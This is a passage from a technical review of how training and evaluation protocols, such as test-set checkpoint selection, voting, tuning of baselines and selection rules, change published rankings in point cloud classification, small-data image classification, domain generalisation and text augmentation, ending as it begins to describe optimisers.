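A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds by measuring the surfaces of objects. The points have no particular order and don't sit on a grid as pixels do, so an ordinary image network can't process them directly. The usual benchmark is ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers typically sample 1,024 points from each object. Each test object accounts for 0.04 percentage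 points of accuracy, so a lead of half a percentage point is about twelve objects.

### Four networks and a steady rise

PointNet, from 2017, runs every point through the same small network and then keeps the highest value of each feature across all the points, so the order of the points doesn't matter. It never compares a point with its neighbours. PointNet++ groups nearby points and processes each group first. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes the links as the features change. RSCNN weights each neighbour by its position relative to the central point.

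*Relation-Shape Convolutional Neural Network for Point Cloud Analysis* (2019), which introduced RSCNN, lists PointNet at 89.2%, PointNet++ at 90.7%, DGCNN at 92.2% and RSCNN at 93.6%. Princeton's official leaderboard also lists RSCNN at 93.6%. Researchers submit their scores and a link to their paper, but the required format has no field for how they trained or tested the network. Without these details, the scores suggest that each more elaborate way of comparing neighbouring points improved accuracy.

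Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, tested this by retraining all four networks under the rules of the earlier papers. They added a fifth, SimpleView, which they built as a plain baseline. They use the word "protocol" for everything outside the architecture that researchers can control, including how they pick and score the final model. The protocols differ in five ways:

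| Protocol | Augmentation | Loss | Checkpoint | Training points | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | jitter, rotation, scaling, shifts | cross-entropy | final | fixed | average over rotated copies |
| DGCNN | scaling, shifts | smoothed | best on test set | fixed | none |
| RSCNN | scaling, shifts | cross-entropy | best on test set | resampled | best of 300 votes |
| SimpleView | scaling, shifts | smoothed | final | fixed | none |

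Jitter moves each point slightly at random. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, penalises a network for giving the correct category a low probability, and the smoothed version adds label smoothing. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Under the DGCNN and RSCNN protocols, researchers score the network on the test set after every epoch and report the highest result. Resampling draws new points from each object in every epoch, so the network sees more than 1,024 points per object over training.

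### Changing one rule at a time

Goyal and colleagues changed the rules in steps, starting from PointNet++'s augmentation and a checkpoint chosen on the test set. There was no voting, and each figure is the average of four runs.

| Augmentation | Checkpoint | Loss | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | RSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | best on test | cross-entropy | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
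| PointNet++ | final | cross-entropy | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| DGCNN | final | cross-entropy | 89.1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| DGCNN | final | smoothed | 89.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 91.7 |

PointNet++'s score fell by 1.2 points when the checkpoint was no longer chosen on the test set. DGCNN's augmentation then added 2.3 points and the smoothed loss another 0.6. The augmentation helped mainly because it leaves out rotation. ModelNet40's objects all face the same way, so a network trained on rotated copies has to fit orientations that never occur in the test.

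The other networks also improved, but by different amounts. Better augmentation added 1.7 points to RSCNN, 1.1 to DGCNN and only 0.1 to PointNet. The smoothed loss added 0.8 to DGCNN, 0.6 to RSCNN and 0.1 to PointNet. From the second row to the last, PointNet++ gained 2.9 points and DGCNN 1.9, a difference more than large enough to overturn DGCNN's lead of 0.2.

The order also differs between the first two rows. PointNet++ leads DGCNN by 0.5 points when researchers choose the checkpoint on the test set, but trails by 0.2 when they use the final one. Each network's gain from test-set selection varies with the training setup, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number. PointNet++ gained the most, 1.2 points, when the networks were trained with its own augmentation. With DGCNN's augmentation and the smoothed loss, it gained the least, 0.4 points, while PointNet gained 1.3.

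### The order under each protocol

Goyal and colleagues also ran every network under the complete protocols. These figures are again averages of four runs.

| Network | PointNet++ rules, no vote | PointNet++ rules, vote | RSCNN rules, no vote | RSCNN rules, vote | DGCNN rules | SimpleView rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.0 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| PointNet++ | 89.8 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
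| DGCNN | 90.0 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| RSCNN | 89.4 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| SimpleView | 90.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

PointNet++ trails DGCNN by 0.2 points under its own protocol without voting, but leads by 0.5 under RSCNN's protocol with voting. The standard deviations across runs are between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so with four runs each, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The first result is therefore a tie, and the second only weakly suggests that PointNet++ is better under that protocol.

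The evidence is much firmer under RSCNN's protocol without voting, where PointNet++ led by 0.5 and both networks' scores varied by only 0.1. PointNet++ also led by 0.8 under the SimpleView protocol, about five times the gap that chance would typically produce. PointNet++ therefore has a real lead over DGCNN under a shared modern protocol, though neither network clearly leads under PointNet++'s original protocol.

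Goyal and colleagues make no claim about the absolute order of the earlier networks, because results vary from run to run. They claim that the protocol affects accuracy enough to hide the effect of the architecture, and the table supports this well. PointNet++ gained 3.5 points between the first and fourth columns, more than the published rise of 2.9 points from PointNet++ to RSCNN.

The 2019 paper on RSCNN reported that the network made 31.2% fewer errors than PointNet++, based on an accuracy of 93.6% for RSCNN and a published 90.7% for PointNet++. PointNet++ reaches 93.3% under RSCNN's rules, which reduces the difference in errors to under 5%.

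The published 93.6% is for a version of RSCNN that uses neighbourhoods of three sizes. Its code wasn't available, so Goyal and colleagues retrained the version with one size. In the original paper, the extra sizes raised accuracy from 92.2% to 92.9% without voting. Adding the same 0.7 points to RSCNN's 91.7% under the SimpleView protocol would give 92.4%, still slightly below PointNet++. This estimate is rough because gains don't carry over reliably from one protocol to another.

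The position-based weights in RSCNN clearly help that network. Its developers trained a version without them but with everything else, including voting, and it reached 90.1%, 3.5 points lower than the full network. However, the weights don't make RSCNN better than PointNet++ when both are trained and scored in the same way.

### Why the best of 300 votes favours unstable networks

At test time, PointNet++ votes over rotated copies of each object. RSCNN votes over ten copies with random sizes and randomly sampled points, so its accuracy on the test set varies slightly each time the vote is run. Goyal and colleagues found that RSCNN's developers repeated the whole vote 300 times and reported the highest accuracy.

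In the formula for the expected best of n scores, c(n) is about 2.9 for 300 draws from a normal distribution, so the reported score lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the average vote. Suppose two trained networks both average 92.5%, but their accuracy varies between votes with a standard deviation of 0.05 points (roughly one object) for the first and 0.2 points (five objects) for the second. Their best scores out of 300 will be about 92.6% and 93.1%. The second network ranks higher by about half a point, even though both are equally accurate on average. This gain can't be obtained on new objects, because picking the best vote requires knowing the answers.

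PointNet++ and RSCNN are sensitive to the order of the input points, and Goyal and colleagues argue that these two therefore gain most from the voting procedure. The measured gains fit this only loosely. Under RSCNN's rules, voting added 0.6 points to PointNet++, 0.4 to RSCNN, 0.3 to SimpleView and 0.1 to PointNet, but it also added 0.6 to DGCNN. Random sizes and samples can make any network's predictions vary, even if it isn't sensitive to order. The gains also combine the real benefit of averaging with inflation from picking the highest score, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

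Averaging votes can also affect the ranking, even without selecting the best vote. Under PointNet++'s rules, which don't allow that selection, voting raised RSCNN by 0.8 points and PointNet++ by 0.2. This moved RSCNN from 0.4 points behind to 0.2 ahead, although the 0.2-point lead is within the noise. Users can get the same gain by running the network ten times for each object, so it is legitimate to include it if every network is treated the same way. In the 2019 list, voting accounted for 0.7 points of RSCNN's 1.4-point lead over DGCNN, which was tested without voting.

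### SimpleView and its protocol

The SimpleView protocol takes the best augmentation and loss from the earlier papers and uses nothing from the test set. Researchers set aside part of the training data as a validation set to find the best number of epochs. They then retrain on all the training data for that many epochs and test the final model. The protocol leaves out voting, because comparisons without ensembles are more standard in machine learning, and resampling, which would in effect give the network more training data than PointNet and PointNet++ originally had.

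Goyal and colleagues also tuned the hyperparameters of the four older networks on the validation set and found that the official settings were already close to optimal. This tuning makes the comparison fairer than many, since the developers of a new baseline have a reason to tune it harder than the models they compare it with.

The SimpleView network uses few of the field's ideas. It projects the points onto six planes, at the front, back, left, right, top and bottom of the object, to make six small images in which each pixel records distance. A reduced ResNet-18 processes each image, and a final layer combines the results. On the validation set, one view gave 90.7% accuracy, three gave 92.1% and six gave 92.9%. Earlier projection methods used larger networks pretrained on photographs, but SimpleView is trained from scratch and has 0.8 million parameters, half as many as PointNet++.

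Once the protocol was fixed, the ranking was fairly stable. Under its own protocol, SimpleView scored 93.0%, ahead of PointNet++ at 92.7%, DGCNN at 91.9%, RSCNN at 91.7% and PointNet at 89.2%. SimpleView's standard deviation was 0.4, so its lead over PointNet++ could easily be chance. It had the highest average under every protocol in the table except RSCNN's with voting, where PointNet++ beat it by 0.1. The order of all five stayed the same when the researchers trained on a quarter or half of the data.

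For each of eight other published methods, Goyal and colleagues compared the published score with PointNet++'s score under the most similar protocol they had run. PointNet++ was ahead of three methods, by up to 1.7 points, and at most 0.3 points behind the other five.

The SimpleView paper makes one exception to its rule of equal protocols. If an augmentation or loss can be used with only one architecture, it counts as part of the method, not the protocol. None of the losses and augmentations in the paper's ModelNet40 comparison met this condition. Its test on ScanObjectNN, a benchmark of about 15,000 noisy scans of real objects, comes closer to meeting it. SimpleView scored 79.5% there, and the best earlier network scored 78.5%. The test followed the benchmark's official protocol but added image cropping and scaling, which suit a network that works on images. Whether the one-point lead is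 due to the architecture therefore depends on whether these additions count as part of it.

### PointNeXt and a comparison with a published score

Qian, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PointNeXt*, took the argument further by searching for a better training recipe for PointNet++. They raised its accuracy on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN from 77.9% to 86.1% without changing the architecture. The largest single gain, 3.5 percentage points, came from resampling the point cloud, which the SimpleView protocol had deliberately left out. Label smoothing added 1.3 percentage points, while removing jitter and including each point's height in the input added 1.1 each. A better optimiser and learning-rate schedule accounted for most of the rest.

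Qian and colleagues note in their abstract that 86.1% is higher than the published 85.4% for PointMLP, then one of the best networks. But PointMLP had been trained without the new recipe. When they retrained it with that recipe, it reached 87.1% and was ahead again.

| Network | Published | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| PointNet++ | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| DGCNN | 78.1 | 86.0 |
| PointMLP | 85.4 | 87.1 |

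PointMLP led PointNet++ by 7.5 points in the published figures but by only 1.0 under the shared recipe. Most of the published lead therefore came from training, and the remaining lead is small for three runs with standard deviations of 0.7. Similarly, PointNeXt, the enlarged version of PointNet++ that Qian and colleagues propose, scored 87.7%, which is 2.3 points above PointMLP's published result but only 0.6 above PointMLP with equal training.

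Qian and colleagues report that the recipe raises PointNet++'s score on ModelNet40 from 91.9% to 92.8%, in a table of results for 1,024 points. But the 2019 RSCNN paper gives 91.9% as PointNet++'s score with 5,000 points and surface normals, and 90.7% as its score with 1,024 points and no normals. The real improvement from the recipe may therefore be closer to two percentage points than one.

Qian and colleagues cite SimpleView as their reason for leaving out voting in classification. They still used ten votes for labelling the parts of objects, where they found it hard to match the best published scores without voting because the leading methods were so close. Voting added about half a point on that task.

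### Protocols in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are now more open about voting. *PointGAC* (2025) and *Point-RTD* (2025) both report ModelNet40 accuracy with and without it, which at least lets readers compare like with like. *Point-RTD* describes a majority of ten votes as standard, while *UPP* (2025) leaves voting out because it takes too much computing time.

The other rules still differ between papers. *Graph Smoothing for Enhanced Local Geometry Learning in Point Cloud Analysis* (2026) reports 94.5% on ModelNet40 after 500 epochs with random-shift augmentation. In *Pointy*, Szafer, Kraft and Belter (2026) complain that training and evaluation protocols differ too much for fair comparison. They retrained eight earlier models for 100 epochs on 2,048 points, with random rotation as the only augmentation and no voting. But they report the best accuracy seen on the test set, a practice the SimpleView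 protocol was designed to avoid.

Their ranking is also very different. PointNet ties with PointMLP for first place at 91.6%, and PointNet++ scores 90.7%. Under the SimpleView protocol, PointNet had been 3.5 points behind PointNet++. Rotation probably explains some of this change, since removing rotation and jitter had helped PointNet++ far more than PointNet in the earlier experiments. The rest warrants caution because Szafer and colleagues give no spread across runs. They also list the same size and computing cost for PointNet and PointNet++, while Goyal and colleagues list PointNet as twice as large, so one of the two rows may contain an error. Szafer and colleagues used a constant learning rate and tuned nothing, and they acknowledge that this may have held back the transformers, which scored below the older designs.

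Two studies from November 2026 choose checkpoints without using the test set. Yu and Xia (2026), in *MS-Point*, select checkpoints on validation data, test once, and repeat the whole process with five seeds. They report published scores under their original protocols and, for some of them, add their own reruns with the same number of input points and no voting. Rerunning the earlier MM-Point made little difference to the comparison on ModelNet40. Their method leads its published score by 1.2 points and the rerun by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.35 for the lead over the rerun.

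Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, trained ten networks with one recipe and three seeds on ten of ModelNet40's categories. They chose each checkpoint using 15% of the training data, then tested the networks on objects corrupted by noise, missing parts and distortions. With ordinary training, DGCNN was the most accurate, at 80.6%. They also trained every network with an additional loss that is lower when the network represents an object the same way after it is rotated, made noisy or partly hidden. In the seed they report in most detail, DGCNN then fell to fifth, at 78.8%, while PointMLP and RIConv++ tied for first at 82.3%. With the other two seeds, PointNet++ was first.

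The researchers conclude that differences between families of networks are consistent across seeds, but rankings of individual models aren't. One of the ten networks, RISurConv, fell from 89.2% to 75.3% on clean objects under the additional loss. It recovered fully when they phased the loss in over the first ten epochs, so the shared training recipe had caused the drop.

Papers therefore agree more on voting than on any other part of the protocol. Training length, augmentation, the number of points and the choice of checkpoint still vary between papers, and newer kinds of model are tested under new rules. *Projector Is All You Train* (2026) uses the same 2,468 test objects to test a language model that names each object in its own words. The score depends on which of two prompts the model receives and on a second AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which judges whether the answer is right.

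## Tuned plain baselines against specialised methods

Most of PointMLP's published lead over PointNet++ disappeared once both had the same training recipe. Published leads often shrink this way because researchers tune their new method carefully but train the plain baseline, the standard method they compare it with, on default settings. Researchers have since tuned the baseline too in at least three fields: image classification with very few examples, classification of data from a new source, and text classification.

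### Learning from a few dozen images per class

A neural network with only a few hundred training images tends to memorise them. Researchers have proposed many specialised remedies, such as using preset filters instead of learned ones or changing the loss function. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight of these methods with a standard network trained with cross-entropy. The six data sets were everyday photographs from ImageNet, tiny photographs (ciFAIR-10), bird species (CUB), satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC 2018) and medieval handwriting (CLaMM).

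The search tuned only three hyperparameters for the baseline. It drew the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1, both on a logarithmic scale, and chose the batch size from three values. The specialised methods had the same base network, optimiser and number of trials, and the search also covered their own extra settings. The search method, ASHA, starts many configurations and stops those with low validation accuracy early, leaving more computing time for the promising ones.

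Brigato and colleagues used about 40% of the training images as the validation set. They then retrained each winning configuration on all the training images with ten seeds and scored it on separate test images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Data set | Images per class | Trials | Tuned baseline | Harmonic Networks | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
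| ImageNet | 50 | 100 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| ciFAIR-10 | 50 | 250 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| CUB | 30 | 100 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| EuroSAT | 50 | 250 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| ISIC 2018 | 80 | 100 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
| CLaMM | 50 | 100 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Average | | | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.9 |

Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from preset wave patterns, had the highest average, and the baseline came second. The baseline's average was about 3 points or more above those of Deep Hybrid Networks, OLÉ, a gradient penalty, the cosine loss, Full Convolution, Dual Selective Kernel Networks and T-vMF Similarity.

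The usual defaults for large data sets are a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. On ciFAIR-10 these gave about 46% accuracy, compared with about 58% for the best combination. Small training sets seem to need much stronger weight decay.

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, extended the benchmark to ten specialised methods. They dropped ImageNet and ran three separate searches for each of the other five data sets, each on a different subset where possible. With default settings, the baseline averaged 57.7%, below every specialised method. Tuning three settings raised it to 70.2%, behind only Harmonic Networks at 74.0%.

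Harmonic Networks led the tuned baseline by 3.8 points in the second study, compared with 0.7 on the same five data sets in the first. OLÉ had been well behind the baseline in the first study but was now within half a point of it. Luck in the search probably explains part of the difference between the studies, because the first ran only one search on each data set, with very few validation images. The second study therefore gives stronger evidence that Harmonic Networks beat a tuned baseline, but it weakens the claim that the baseline clearly beats the other methods.

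### What happened to the published leads

For four methods, Brigato and colleagues could compare their results with the original papers on the same kind of data and network:

| Method | Data | Published baseline | Published method | Tuned baseline | Method, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
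| Auxiliary Learning | CUB | 37.2 | 44.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |
| Cosine loss | CUB | 51.9 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 66.9 |

After tuning, the cosine loss went from 15.7 points ahead of the baseline to 3.9 behind, because its accuracy hardly changed while the baseline gained 18.9 points. Auxiliary Learning gained 11.5 points but still lost its lead, because the baseline gained 28.6. Harmonic Networks stayed ahead, but their lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.8. The comparison isn't exact, since the training subsets differ and the retuned CIFAR-10 results use ciFAIR-10, whose test set has no duplicates of training images. Those differences are much too small to explain the changes on CUB.

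The baseline in the original cosine loss paper had a tuned learning rate but a small, fixed weight decay. Brigato and colleagues tried a grid of both settings on ciFAIR-10 and found that the cosine loss beat cross-entropy at six of the eight weight decays. Cross-entropy won only when they tuned both settings. So a paper can truthfully report a tuned baseline without having tuned the setting that mattered most for it.

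Even after tuning, the ranking depended on other parts of the training setup. Brigato and colleagues continued training on handwriting images twice as wide, with the same hyperparameters. The baseline rose from 75.3% to 81.5%, while OLÉ rose from 71.4% to 83.7% and overtook it.

A related test also favours the plain baseline, though less strongly. In *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge*, Barz, Brigato and colleagues (2021) combined standard networks, common competition tricks and thorough tuning on an ImageNet subset with 100 images per class. They reached 69.7% accuracy and beat half the entries in the 2021 challenge, a good result for a method with nothing specialised in it.

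*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites this finding as a sign that reported gains may partly reflect more thorough tuning.

### The DomainBed protocol

In domain generalisation, researchers train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a new one. The PACS data set, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, so they might train a network on the first three and test it on the sketches. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Specialised methods are designed to find features that work in every domain.

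Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test system called DomainBed to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven data sets. The protocol works as follows:

1. Every method starts from the same network with the same augmentation. For five data sets this is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with random crops, flips and colour changes, and a 10% chance of turning an image grey. The two data sets of handwritten digits use a small network and no augmentation.
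2. The researchers hide one domain for the test and train on the rest, and they do this for each domain in turn.
3. They draw configurations from a published distribution. For ResNet-50, the learning rate lies between 0.00001 and about 0.0003, the batch size between 8 and about 45, and the weight decay between 0.000001 and 0.01, all on a logarithmic scale. Specialised methods add their own settings to the search.
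4. Each method gets 20 random trials for each hidden domain.
5. A rule declared beforehand picks one of the 20.
6. The researchers repeat the whole study three times with new configurations, starting parameters and data splits, and report the mean and its standard error.

This required training 45,900 networks in total. The repeats in the last step matter because a method can win through a lucky search, and running the winning configuration with extra seeds wouldn't reveal that.

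ERM scored higher than the best published results on four data sets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. This comparison is unfair to the specialised methods, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, whereas most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, and they suspect that augmentation and tuning also helped. The comparison inside DomainBed doesn't have this problem, and no method's average there beat ERM's by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. The result held when they later expanded the benchmark to fourteen methods.

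### How the selection rule moved the results

Choosing a configuration is harder here than in ordinary classification, because the researcher has no validation data from the new domain. DomainBed offers three selection rules. Training-domain validation holds out 20% of each training domain and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on those examples. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out domains, and retrains the best configuration on all training domains. Test-domain validation uses held-out examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this rule a valid way to benchmark, but they include it and allow only one evaluation per configuration.

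These are average accuracies over the seven data sets for ERM and four of the specialised methods:

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL and MMD train the network to produce similar features in every domain. IRM trains it to produce features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Of the nine methods, IRM ranked eighth under training-domain validation and second under test-domain validation.

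Nearly all of that movement comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of red and blue digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. On this dataset, IRM scored 51.8% under the training-domain rule and 70.2% under the test-domain rule, while ERM scored 52.0% and 58.5%. A network that ignores colour can do well in a new domain, but it may score worse on validation examples from domains where colour helps predict the label. The training-domain rule would then exclude the configurations that IRM was designed to find.

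With Colored MNIST excluded, ERM leads IRM by 1.8 points even under the test-domain rule, and it leads MMD under all three rules. Whether IRM beats ERM on Colored MNIST, an artificial problem, therefore depends on the rule, but there is little reason to prefer IRM elsewhere.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. This seems right, since every rule relies on an assumption about how the new domain resembles the old ones, and a user has to make that assumption too. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends selection on the test domain as more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without checking it on some data from the new source. That may be true, but anyone with labelled examples from the new source could also train on them, so the comparison would need a baseline that does.

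Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that even under DomainBed's protocol, information from the test data can leak in through the hyperparameter search space if the people who set the ranges already know which values did well in earlier tests. Yu recommends testing each trained model on several new domains, and suggests starting from networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

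### Domain generalisation in 2025 and 2026

Recent results support the warning about baselines better than the claim that nothing beats ERM. Dong, Li and colleagues applied a similar protocol to classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). They gave ERM and eight specialised methods the default configuration plus ten random trials each, selected the best configuration for each method by training-domain validation, and averaged its results over three seeds. In the abstract, they describe the gains over ERM as marginal.

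The word "marginal" fits only some of the tasks, mainly the sentiment analysis, where the best lead over ERM was 1.0 point. On diagnosing faults in motors, the specialised method MOOSA reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. On recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best method, MBCD, led ERM by 5.1 points. Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates such leads, but three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher average than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains. Those comparisons share data sets, so they aren't independent. The results better support Dong and colleagues' claim that no method wins everywhere. MBCD, for instance, came last on the motor faults, below ERM.

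A gain can also depend on how much of the network the baseline can adjust. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beats ERM by 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed data sets when only the layers on top of a frozen pretrained network are trained. When a ResNet-18 was trained in full on PACS, with photographs as the held-out domain, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest of the four domains, so this test left little room for a difference, and a test on sketches would be more informative.

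Some papers still use old baseline figures. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists SAGM, a specialised method, at 86.4% and ERM at 83.8%. DomainBed's ERM reached 85.7% in 2020, which would leave SAGM only 0.7 points ahead, less than its standard error. On photographs of wild animals, the paper's ERM results match the 2020 figures exactly in all four domains, including the standard errors, so they were almost certainly copied. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids the problem by rerunning ERM itself and keeping the test domain out of checkpoint selection.

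*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its method, EQRM, beats ERM on DomainBed's averages, but warns that averages can mislead when the aim is to do well in unfavourable domains. DomainBed has only four or six domains per data set, too few to measure performance in unfavourable domains properly.

### Text augmentation and pretrained transformers

In text classification, the new method is often a form of augmentation and the baseline is the same classifier without it. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested whether two popular forms help BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes others. Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into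 German and back. Both had helped older networks, which were trained from random parameters.

They used six data sets and training sets from 500 examples up to several thousand. They tuned each model's learning rate, dropout and number of epochs separately for no augmentation, EDA and back-translation. Each search tried 30 random configurations with three seeds. They then trained the best configuration with 20 seeds, kept the ten runs with the highest validation accuracy and averaged their test scores. They also doubled the number of trials to check that the search had been long enough.

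The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The rows for the two older kinds of network, LSTM and CNN, come from the earlier study that introduced EDA.

| Model | 500 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| CNN | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| XLNet | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The figures for the transformers use the better of the two augmentations, so augmentation had twice as many trials as the baseline. That alone should produce a small gain, which makes the gains of zero more convincing. BERT's gains depend heavily on one data set, MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Without MNLI, the gains fall well below one point at every size.

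Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety of wording that augmentation is supposed to add. Consistent with this, BERT had the least pretraining of the three models and gained the most from augmentation. But three models are too few to confirm the explanation, and the comparison with older networks combines two studies that share only three data sets.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, found that many of the published gains arose because earlier studies had stopped training the baseline too soon. Piedboeuf and Langlais instead trained until 50 epochs had passed without improvement, and tuned the learning rate and label smoothing. On a task of sorting questions into six types, BERT's score without augmentation rose from a published 79.4% to 91.6%.

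They also included a control that trains on exact copies of the original sentences. Copies add no variety, but they do lengthen each epoch. The scores are averages over five tasks and 15 runs, with about 10 or 20 original training sentences:

| Training data added | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
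| New sentences from GPT-3.5, given three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real extra sentences | 66.1 | 70.7 |

EDA and back-translation did no better than copying, apart from a 0.2-point difference that is probably noise. Sentences written by a language model helped much more. They bring in outside knowledge, so they are in effect additional data. Results varied greatly between tasks. With ten original sentences, GPT-3.5's examples raised accuracy on film reviews from 62.4% to 87.7% but lowered it on irony detection from 54.1% to 49.2%.

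Newer work mostly agrees. *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (2025) reports that generated examples improved every model tested except RoBERTa-large, which got worse however many were added. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) concludes that word-level augmentation helps traditional classifiers more than BERT, but this conclusion summarises earlier experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

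### Better search spaces, larger models and other data

Giving every method the same number of trials avoids the advantage that unequal searches give the new method, but it can favour the plain method when the trials are few. DANN, one of the methods in DomainBed, has at least five settings that ERM lacks, so good configurations may fill a smaller share of its search space. Twenty random trials would then be less likely to find a good configuration for DANN than for ERM, and *Moment Alignment* used only five trials to save time.

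The search ranges also matter. The first version of DomainBed lists a range of 1 to 10,000 for Mixup's blending strength, although the default is 0.2. If the experiments used that range, the random search could never have drawn the default, and most of its trials would have blended images almost half and half. Mixup still came within 0.1 points of first place, so a better range might have put it ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their results don't rule out specialised methods beating ERM.

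More tuning isn't always better. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) compares entries to a brain-scan challenge by how much the teams tuned their pretraining. Teams that did no tuning performed worse on average, but on classification tasks minimal tuning gave the best results. The teams chose how much to tune, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

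It also helps to know which side a tuning imbalance favours. *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* (2026) tries 200 random configurations per data set for the baselines but uses one fixed configuration for the new method, so under-tuned baselines can't explain any win for the new method there. In most of the cases above, the imbalance favoured the new method, as it has in comparisons of new optimisers with poorly tuned AdamW.

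Larger models and outside data can change the results far more than any of these methods. In the small-image benchmark, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 75.9% on skin lesions, compared with 69.7% for the best method without pretraining. On medieval handwriting, which looks nothing like ImageNet's photographs, the pretrained network scored 2.0 points lower than the best method without pretraining.

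Dong and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, without further training. On a data set of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, CLIP's largest version scored 91.1%, 20 points above the best specialised method. On the kitchen activities it scored 33.0%, below ERM's 59.8%.

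## Optimiser comparisons and the choice of search space

On small image sets, the cosine loss beat cross-entropy at most fixed values of weight decay, but lost once researchers also tuned weight decay. Several well-known rankings of optimisers also disappeared or reversed when researchers tuned a few more settings. The choice of optimiser can in turn affect how classifiers rank, because some optimisers suit one architecture much better than another.

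### What the optimisers do at each step

For every parameter, training calculates a gradient g, the rate at which the error rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves the parameter the other way:

new parameter = old parameter − η × g

Here η is the learning rate. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and training can break down.

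Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum u of past gradients:

u = γ × previous u + g

new parameter = old parameter − η × u

The momentum setting γ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. If the gradient g stays the same, the sum u grows to g / (1 − γ), which is ten times g when γ is 0.9, so steady progress speeds up. If the gradient keeps changing sign, most of the sum cancels, which damps zigzagging.

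Adam keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square:

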